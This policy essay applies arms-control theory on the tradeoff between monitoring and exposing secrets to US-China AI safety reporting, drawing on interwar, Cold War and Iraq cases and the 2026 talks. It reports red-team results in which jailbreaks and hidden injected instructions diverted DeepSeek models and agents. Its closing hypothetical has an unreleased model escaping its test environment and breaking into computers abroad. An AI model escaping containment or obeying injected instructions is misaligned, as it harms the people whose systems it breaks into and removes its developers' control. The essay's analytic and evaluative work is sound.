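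The two states may also need different amounts of help to test each other's models. The United States can test China's downloadable models without asking, but China can't test an unreleased American model. Terms that look equal could therefore expose one state far more than the other.

### Monitoring that costs too much

Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of running inspections because they consider it negligible compared with the cost of arming. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes that cost but leaves out the security risk. The paper asks when two countries will pay for enough monitoring to enforce a pause in advanced AI development. The two models have different upper limits on monitoring but similar lower limits.

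In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. A country caught in time gets 1, because the other restarts its own programme. If the chance of being caught in time is p, a country that cheats gets 3.2 − 2.2p on average. That is no better than the 2.5 from pausing once p reaches about 32%.

This figure depends on detection coming early enough for the other country to respond. If the country that is behind started a secret programme at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. A 32% chance of catching the programme within that time is affordable, since both countries would be willing to pay for up to about 49%. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. One launched after 24 months would need less than 6 months,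 and the most the countries are willing to spend would buy only about a 27% chance of catching it in time. Cooperation stops working after month 18.9.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the date has no value as a forecast. But the example shows that an agreement can pass the test when the states sign it and fail later, even if the visible gap between them doesn't change. A real agreement would also have to stay below the upper limits set by cost and by security.

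A detection rate high enough to deter a cheater may still be too low to reassure a nervous government. At 32% detection, a secret advance would go undetected 68% of the time. A legislature that wanted at least an 80% chance of catching it would be asking for a far higher detection rate than either country in the example would choose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that governments settle such questions politically. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, and according to Daley neither number came from a technical expert. Opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which raises the other side's fear of espionage.

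### Applying the model to AI safety reports

The quantities in the model have rough counterparts in an agreement that requires states to report AI safety results.

| In the model | In an AI reporting agreement |
|---|---|
| Arming | Secretly developing a model that the agreement forbids, or hiding one that it requires the state to report |
| A's own monitoring (τ_c) | Tests of models that anyone can use or download, satellite images of data centres, spies |
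| Monitoring with B's help (τ_o) | The same, plus reports, declarations of training runs and access to repeat a test |
| B's gain from arming (B_n − V) | The military or bargaining value of having the model before the rival can respond |
| A's gain from B's openness (A_o − A_c) | What A can do with the scores, test methods and known failures |
| Surplus from the deal (S) | Savings from a slower race, fewer accidents and fewer costly surprises |

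An analyst probably can't put reliable numbers on most of these, but may still be able to judge whether a proposed reporting rule would help the rival more than it would help catch cheating. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI as a whole in a "dead zone" for arms control, partly because inspections could expose algorithms and military vulnerabilities.

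The model fits best when cheating is a definite act. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. An undeclared run would be a clear breach, much like a hidden missile. But computing power is only an indicator of capability. A more efficient method can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and some models gain abilities by using more computing power when they answer, without a new training run.

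Daley's agreement also lets a state train whatever it likes as long as it declares the run, so the surplus comes only from avoiding surprises. That may be enough if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. If the leader thinks its lead could become permanent, it would lose more than it gained from a duty to give warning, and it would have no reason to sign even if monitoring revealed nothing else.

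#### Where the fit is poor

In the model, B either tries to arm or doesn't. But AI capability rises gradually, often as a by-product of civilian work, so a state can approach a forbidden level without deciding to cross it. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if a state can choose how much to arm, but that still assumes the state knows how much it has armed. An AI developer may not know what its system can do until it tests it.

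The model also has no false alarms. A may miss an attempt to arm but never accuses a state that has complied. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make little difference, but deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because complying no longer protects a state from punishment.

AI tests could have a high error rate. Suppose an agreement forbids models that succeed in more than half of their attempts at a cyberattack exercise, and inspectors run the exercise 20 times. A permitted model with a true success rate of 45% would appear to break the rule in about 25% of inspections, by succeeding 11 or more times. A forbidden model with a true success rate of 55% would pass in about 41% of inspections, by succeeding 10 times or fewer. More runs would reduce these errors.

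More runs would not help if the inspectors were bad at elicitation. A forbidden model could still get a low score because they didn't know how to bring out its ability. The developer may know how, but telling them would reveal one of the more valuable items in a safety report. In the model, B can always make itself transparent enough by opening up further, but with AI, B may have to teach A how to use the system before A can check the result.

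This also creates a different kind of tradeoff from the one that mainly concerns Coe and Vaynman, in which inspectors learn secrets while looking for something else, such as a base's defences while searching it for banned weapons. A report that measures capability can harm the state even if inspectors see nothing else, because the score itself is useful to a rival.

Two further assumptions probably make a deal look easier than it would be. The first is that everyone learns immediately when B has armed, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. But a state with a new way to break into networks might keep it secret and use it by surprise, as Green and Long's work on clandestine capabilities suggests. Cheating would then be more tempting and harder to discover.

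The second is that A and B know everything about each other except whether B has tried to arm. In practice, A may not know how much a report would harm B. Before the 2003 war, American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and largely missed how far it came from fear for the regime's survival.

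## Checking the theory against past arms control

Coe and Vaynman test their model on Iraq and two earlier arms races, one between the world wars and the other during the Cold War. The model predicts a closed deal where rivals can already see enough of each other's weapons, an open deal where inspectors would learn little beyond whether a state is complying, and no deal otherwise.

Coe and Vaynman chose these three settings because they differ in period, weapons and states involved. For Iraq and the interwar years, they considered almost every deal the states could have made. The Cold War had too many negotiations for that, so they picked two pairs, each consisting of a failed negotiation and a later successful one on similar weapons.

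The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important. But the tradeoff didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. The figure includes everything the states spent, whatever their reasons, and Coe and Vaynman say only that a severe tradeoff "sometimes arose" in each setting.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and prove that it had done so. American intelligence couldn't check this alone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept hiding most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

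Inspectors therefore needed access to almost everything, including Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. Inspectors would therefore have seen colocated secrets, meaning sensitive information that sits beside what they came to check. The danger to Saddam was real, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

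On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces or sites connected with Saddam's security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States kept demanding more access, Iraq kept resisting, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

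The tapes are good evidence of Iraq's motive because the speakers didn't expect outsiders to hear them. They also fit poorly with the "deterrence by doubt" account that Baliga and Sjöström used. The usual version of that account is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this and a good deal against it.

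Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the war would not have happened without the tradeoff. That is harder to accept, because a government trying to overthrow Saddam might not have let him stay in power even with proof that he had disarmed.

### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships. The treaties had no inspections and needed none, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. In a 1932 memorandum quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty wrote that on the number of ships and the size of their guns "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". A country might exceed its tonnage limit slightly without anyone noticing, but so small an excess mattered little.

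The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. A country with conscription could call up trained men quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so spies could not tell how strong a country would be in a war. Inspectors could judge this better than spies. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials thought the supervision had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused.

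Britain refused inspections because, according to the Admiralty's memorandum, some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which it could tolerate only while other countries didn't know. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain also wanted to hide this weakness from France, a friendly country it had guaranteed against German attack under the Treaty of Locarno. Inspections would have shown France how little the guarantee was worth. The United States similarly worried that inspections could reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

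This comparison is the most convincing because the governments, the period and the quarrels were the same for ships and aircraft, but outsiders could count only the ships. Other differences might also matter. For example, battleships were very expensive, so limiting them may have saved more money than limiting aircraft. But that would not explain why British officials privately told one another that inspections would reveal their weakness.

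Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have avoided inspections on land by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could then have spotted any violation, but the economic cost would probably have been far too high.

### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. Neither side could yet check a freeze well enough from outside, so the proposal included extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials didn't want them either. A 1964 government paper warned that one kind of inspection "might disclose sensitive U.S. information on warhead or penetration aid characteristics". Penetration aids are devices that help a warhead get past missile defences.

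The CIA had already raised this worry in a secret 1951 estimate. It noted that the more thorough the inspections, the less the Soviet Union could hide, but "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The agency judged, subject by subject, which side would learn more. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily on atomic research, because Soviet spies knew little about the American programme. It expected the United States to gain more on general conditions, such as the economy and the quality of military training, because Soviet society was so closed.

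The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar agreement in 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I). By then spy satellites were good enough to replace inspectors, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Satellites could detect launchers but not reliably the missiles inside them, so negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. This change is strong evidence that the agreement depended on what each side could see for itself.

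The failure in 1964 is weaker evidence. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons then, and a freeze would have kept it behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. The Soviets might have refused even if satellites had made inspections unnecessary.

### The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the land-based intermediate-range missiles that the superpowers negotiated over in the 1980s. The missiles were small, and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time.

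The United States wanted to ban the SS-20 missile, but the Soviet plant that made it also made the SS-25, which would remain legal. Inspectors looking for SS-20s would also have learned about the SS-25. Soviet officials refused the inspections, believing they would be used to discover "the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet ...".

American officials eventually turned against their own proposal for on-site inspections because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

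In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous access to only one production plant, where it would use a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. It knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the terms were good enough.

The Soviet position changed as well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe. He said foreigners would find the divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the old resistance to inspections had been basically "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

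The superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, after arguing about verification until the last few weeks. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two rounds show an agreement becomes possible when both sides see the tradeoff as mild. The new inspection terms reduced what each side would reveal, but the tradeoff also seemed milder because Soviet leaders decided that inspections had never been as dangerous as their generals claimed. If the leaders were right, the refusal in the first round protected the generals' reputations at least as much as it protected the country.

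### Other explanations for the rarity of arms control

Trachtenberg, a former US defence official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that agreements fail because rivals want incompatible things. In Trachtenberg's account, the United States wants stability, while Russia and China want to replace the existing world order and are building weapons to do it. On this view, inspections don't address the cause of failure. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when needed least, since the countries that could easily agree have no reason to.

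States with incompatible aims can still reach arms control agreements. The interwar powers limited ships but not aircraft, although they had the same conflicting aims when they discussed each. The superpowers were still bitter rivals when they signed the INF Treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021) add in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the two sides negotiated it even though the Soviet Union was violating earlier agreements.

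States' aims may better explain why agreements end. Germany and Japan abandoned the interwar naval limits after political changes at home, and the United States left the INF Treaty after Russia violated it. Aims also affect how dangerous inspections are. Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors because the United States wanted to overthrow him, so in Iraq's case it is hard to separate the effect of aims from the danger of inspections.

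Another possibility is that governments never seriously try to negotiate. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that two states must be willing to bargain before inspections can become a problem. Leaders may be unwilling because they see little danger in having no agreement, or because they fear that if they seem eager, the other side will demand concessions on something else. Weisiger thinks it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to make the superpowers see the danger.

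The freeze talks failed only two years after that crisis, so alarm and willingness to talk were not enough to produce an agreement. But Coe and Vaynman chose cases in which the states negotiated, so their evidence can show why those talks failed but not how many rivals never began talks. If most never do, arms control could be rare more because rivals are unwilling to talk than because of the tradeoff.

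Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially on hawks who reject any agreement that might let the other side cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves were largely arguing about how much monitoring was enough. If monitoring had revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, leaders could have given the hawks as much of it as they wanted. This is a good answer for the United States, but it works less well for the Soviet Union in 1986. The argument there was over whether inspections would do any harm at all, and new leaders settled it by overruling the army.

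Coe and Vaynman also considered whether states simply preferred to limit offensive weapons, but found little support for this in the interwar records. Governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

Vaynman, one of the same scholars, offers the most developed alternative in *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book based partly on a list of about 225 agreements since 1713. Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country makes agreements more likely because other states become less sure how that country will behave. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't sign anything. If a change of leader lowers that figure to nearer 50%, an agreement with intensive monitoring may become worth the risk. Upheaval can also worry states that had trusted each other to show restraint informally, and they may then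 want a written agreement with light monitoring as a precaution.

The INF Treaty fits this account well. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were discussing how far the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican election losses had weakened President Reagan. In September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Because the political changes and the new inspection terms came at about the same time, the INF talks alone cannot show which mattered more. But political upheaval does not explain the difference between ships and aircraft. The book also still accepts the tradeoff, since it lists exposing vulnerabilities among the drawbacks of monitoring.

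### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range weapons and included on-site inspections. Both countries accepted the inspections for years, so they evidently could tolerate what the inspections revealed.

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and Albertson (2026) calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from then on. In *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Drozdenko (2026) says Russia was trying to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. The war may also have made inspections more dangerous for Russia, because the United States was arming a country that had begun to strike Russian bases. Russia could easily have had both motives.

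Fear of exposure explains much less about the final months. The Quincy Institute notes that in September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the treaty's "central quantitative limits" for another year. Keeping only those limits would not have required the United States to admit inspectors. President Trump said in January, "If it expires, it expires", and has since called for a better agreement that includes China. The Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* reports that American officials had already begun exploring ways to deploy more warheads. Doubts about whether Russia would keep to the limits may have played a part, but they reflect a fear of cheating rather than of exposure.

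A simpler explanation for China's position than fear of inspectors is that it also has less reason to accept limits, with just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The three countries are not yet close enough to an agreement for inspections to be the obstacle.

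The expiry therefore fits Weisiger's explanation better than Coe and Vaynman's. It also suggests that good inspection terms can't make governments want an agreement, even though they can remove one obstacle for those that do.

### Signs that a security cost is real

Any state, including one that is cheating, can claim that inspections or reports would endanger it. Private records, such as the Admiralty's memorandum and Saddam's tapes, are the best evidence of whether the claim is sincere. But other governments rarely see such records in time, so they have to judge by how the state behaves.

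Negotiators can learn whether a state's fear for its secrets is likely to be sincere by offering narrower terms. A state that fears for a particular secret should be interested in an arrangement that protects it, as the Soviet Union was in 1987. If the state answers each narrower offer with a new objection, the fear is more likely to be a pretext.

A state that really fears exposing its secrets will also tend to refuse inspections where those secrets are and accept them elsewhere. The Soviet Union opposed inspections at home but accepted them in 1959 in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to protect. This sign can mislead, however, as it could have in Iraq. The office that protected Saddam was also responsible for hiding weapons, so Iraq would have obstructed many of the same visits if it had still had any.

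The state asking for access should consider whether it would accept the same terms itself. If its own agencies object, as American agencies did in the 1960s and 1980s, its rival's objections are probably sincere. A demand for openness can also be a pretext. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad.

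It also matters whether exposure would harm the country or only embarrass its officials. An enemy could have used what inspectors learned about Britain's empty stores, and Saddam's enemies could have used the layout of his palaces. The leaders who overruled Akhromeyev thought that disclosure would shame him but not give an enemy anything useful. When officials resist disclosure, their government should ask them what the rival could do with the information and have someone outside their department check the answer.

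Finally, a state may offer to drop its objection in return for something unrelated, such as an end to arms shipments. That concession would not make the information less useful to a rival, so the offer suggests that the state can tolerate the exposure and is refusing in order to bargain.

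## Judging how severe the tradeoff is for AI

Those signs help a government judge an objection that a rival has already made. An analyst can judge in advance whether AI safety reports would expose too much by asking how easily outsiders can tell military AI from civilian AI, how widely armed forces and businesses use it, what other secrets the tests could expose, and how much the rival already knows. For the United States and China, the first two answers are discouraging, while the other two vary widely from model to model.

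### Military and civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to control. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors would learn beyond whether a state is complying. They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

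| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft. Agreements rely on spies and satellites, or restrict what inspectors see |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. States accept intrusive inspections because these reveal little else | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970. The "dead zone" |

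Vaynman and Volpe put five technologies in the dead zone and found only one arms control agreement on any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Their fullest example is anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers failed to ban in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but couldn't find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

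Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, its path of development, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner can convert a civilian version. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI on nearly all of these measures. A model is a file of numbers, and a bank's copy looks the same as a cyber command's. AISI's cyber-range tests with the safeguards off suggest that conversion can also be quick. Deployment may differ more, since armed forces can run their systems on closed networks, but a rival can't see into those.

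AI is also spreading through the economy and government. In the United States and China, companies build the leading models and sell them for ordinary work such as programming. Pozniak and Sania (2026) report in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments are exploring language models for analysis, planning and decision support in military and diplomatic work. Many Chinese developers let anyone, including armies, download their models. Both countries' AI therefore belongs in the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe also expect it to fall.

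However, their forecast for AI goes beyond their data, which excludes technologies that only support or improve weapons. Much military AI does just that. The most similar technology in their data is cyber weapons.

A technology can also change category. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By 1971 it could easily tell the two apart, because space rockets had grown larger and military missiles had moved into silos. Vaynman and Volpe say better satellites had little to do with this, so these changes are a second reason why the United States could drop its demand for inspections before SALT I. States may therefore be able to make a technology easier to monitor by changing how they build and house it.

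### Keeping training apart from military computing

Katzke and Futerman's proposal for AI in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) follows that logic. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about stopping a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks.

Katzke and Futerman expect an artificial superintelligence (ASI) project to need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and to play no part in the economy until it succeeds. States could limit what inspectors learn by keeping the computers that train such a system separate from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman think this would take relatively little effort.

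They also think such an agreement could survive imperfect monitoring, because a race would be so dangerous that each state would prefer to hold back if the other did. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. But the result depends heavily on what a state gets by racing alone. If it got 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 50%.

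Using separate sites would protect secrets that are exposed only because of where they are kept. It would have helped at the Soviet plant that made both the SS-20 and the SS-25. But a safety report showing that a model can break into a defended network reveals that capability no matter where the developer trained the model.

Suppose a report would harm a state by 0.3 on the scale used earlier to predict silence, with 0.1 coming from secrets near the test and 0.2 from the results themselves. At 0.3, three fifths of states stay silent. Perfectly separating the results from the nearby secrets would reduce the harm to 0.2, but two fifths of states would still stay silent.

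The proposal works better for an agreement that limits the size of training runs, since inspectors can check chips and electricity use without measuring what the model can do. That is closer to what Katzke and Futerman have in mind. They concede that an ASI project would be harder to spot if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

### Secrets near the tests

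Separation is still worth considering where the nearby secrets are valuable. These differ between the two countries.

For China, one of the most sensitive details to disclose may be which chips it uses. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in November it extended the rules to overseas data centres where those companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own. Bessent guessed that China was "probably many years behind". A Chinese report that described the hardware behind a test would give American officials evidence instead of a guess. If it named a rented data centre abroad, it could also show them where to apply the restrictions.

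The United States has more to fear from copying. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models and train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless", as Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). If the accusation is true, an American report on a model's unusual skills, and on how testers brought them out, would help such companies choose the outputs most worth copying.

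Testers in both countries may keep other secrets on the same computers, such as the files of an unreleased model. These secrets are easier to protect because a government can send a written report without letting foreign inspectors into the building.

### Models that anyone can test

The objection that a safety report always exposes capability is much weaker when the rival can test the model directly. US government evaluations of Chinese models show how much a rival can learn without a report.

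CAISI estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier, and in 2025 it also measured the weaknesses of three older DeepSeek models. When its testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as American ones to follow hidden instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in making American models look better, but other testers can repeat its work because the models are public.

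If the Chinese government had reported the same results to Washington, it would have given away almost nothing and might have gained some credit for candour. A fuller report could still have given away something valuable, because the developer may know how to get more out of the model than outside testers do. Such a report could also have revealed how much better the next version was.

An American company that sells access to a model over the internet reveals less about it. A Chinese tester can use the model with its safeguards on but can't easily see how it performs with them off. The tester may know nothing about an unreleased model except what leaks out.

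Military systems are even harder to study from outside. Pozniak and Sania searched for published evaluations of AI for foreign policy, including the use of force. They screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Five dealt with real-world problems, such as how language models behave in military decisions or describe territorial disputes. The other seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

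The screen could have missed papers whose abstracts didn't mention the subject, and Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have classified evaluations. They argue that states have strategic reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI and how they test it, and that their suppliers have commercial reasons to say little. Since so little is public, even a short official report on such a system could teach a rival a lot. Pozniak and Sania also warn that several ministries or allies may rely on the same model family, so if one disclosed a failure, a rival might be able to exploit it against the others.

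| Subject of the report | What a rival can find out for itself | Extra cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A model anyone can download | Nearly everything, if its testers are skilled | Low, apart from the developer's own testing methods |
| A model sold as an online service | How it performs with safeguards on | Moderate, mainly from results with safeguards off |
| An unreleased model | Leaks, rumours and guesses from earlier models | High, since the report may confirm that the model exists and show how good it is |
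| A military system | Very little | Highest, since the report may show what the system does, what it connects to and how it fails |

China's best-known models fall mostly in the first row and American ones in the second and third, so a rule requiring both countries to report on their companies' best models would harm the United States more. A rule about military systems could seriously harm either country. Neither should agree to report on unreleased models or military systems merely because it has had no trouble publishing results on released models.

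The ranking has exceptions. A detailed account of an unfixed weakness in a public model can do serious harm if nobody else has found it. A report on an unreleased model does little harm if the company is about to release the model anyway.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China spent much of 2026 arranging talks about AI risks, and what they have announced so far would reveal little about either country's models.

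Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May. The governments announced few details, and Lim and Kok write that the two leaders discussed the idea in May without formalising it.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, confirmed it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said on 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, that the United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

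The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for such incidents and continue the dialogue. China's State Council confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text put it in November.

In a speech on 10 November about plans for the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or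 what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be able to launch major military operations by itself. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account by China's state news agency, says Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

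Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a session of the separate AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. If it did, neither government has reported the outcome. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The promise about human control fits Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that, for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. A state can promise to keep a person in charge of major attacks without revealing how good its models are. Vaynman and Volpe admit that this approach lets a state respond only after a violation has done its damage. In this case it might not be able to respond even then, because a state that has just been attacked can't easily tell whether a human approved the attack. The promise therefore does almost no harm to a state's security,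 but it falls far short of the transparency requirement.

Exchanging testing practices is riskier than it sounds, because the practices that matter most for an accurate result include elicitation methods, which are among the riskiest items to share. Two governments could still safely compare how they decide which models to test, or how many times they repeat a test.

### What each side hopes to learn

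At an Asia Society event in July, Jeannette Chu said the talks were worth holding because they gave the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, asked how Americans could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

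This is a good argument to make to sceptical Americans. It counters the complaint that talking to a rival does the rival a favour, and it holds even if the talks never lead to an agreement. But Chinese officials can read it too. If American diplomats come to find out where China is weak, Chinese diplomats have good reason to arrive with prepared statements and leave out anything Washington doesn't already know. American officials should assume that Chinese diplomats also hope to learn where America is weak, especially since China's minister of state security has already publicly drawn conclusions from American models.

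Whether either side then discloses anything useful depends on how closely their interests align. Suppose telling the other side about a hazard prevents accidents, which is worth 3 to each country, but also gives the listener an advantage that means a loss of 2 for the speaker. The speaker still gains 1 by telling. If the speaker comes to believe the listener will exploit the information more fully, raising the loss to 4, it does better to say nothing. Remarks like Chu's may persuade Americans to attend the talks while making the Chinese more guarded once the talks begin.

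Chinese analysts have concentrated on the shared interest. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, because it starts from their shared vulnerability. Sun thinks named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

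Chinese officials also complain about American motives, saying that they take AI safety seriously but object to measures that could keep China from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the "zero sum" attitude of the United States as the main problem. Bessent's comments after Shenzhen probably did little to change that view. In the same interview in which he praised the military agreement, he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

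American officials are just as suspicious, and the alleged distillation gives them a specific reason. If they believe that Chinese companies are already copying American models with their government's knowledge, they will worry that anything they say about those models will reach those companies. Each government can sincerely believe that it wants to discuss safety while the other wants an advantage.

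Sun's case for the alert system is stronger than the case for a broad exchange of test results, because an alert can be useful even between governments that think this way. But the system only helps if someone uses it. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts how effectively the two governments would use the channel, and points out that it leaves out the companies that build the models. Those companies would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong.

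### What one alert would reveal

Suppose an unreleased model escapes an American company's test environment and enters computers in several countries, including China. The US government sends Beijing an alert with the time of the intrusion and the signs to look for, and adds that the company has stopped the model and that nobody intended the attack.

Chinese officials would learn that an American company has a model that can break into real systems, and that the company failed to contain it. The signs of intrusion might show them which software flaws the model used. They could use the delay between the incident and the alert to estimate how quickly the company noticed and how well it communicates with its government.

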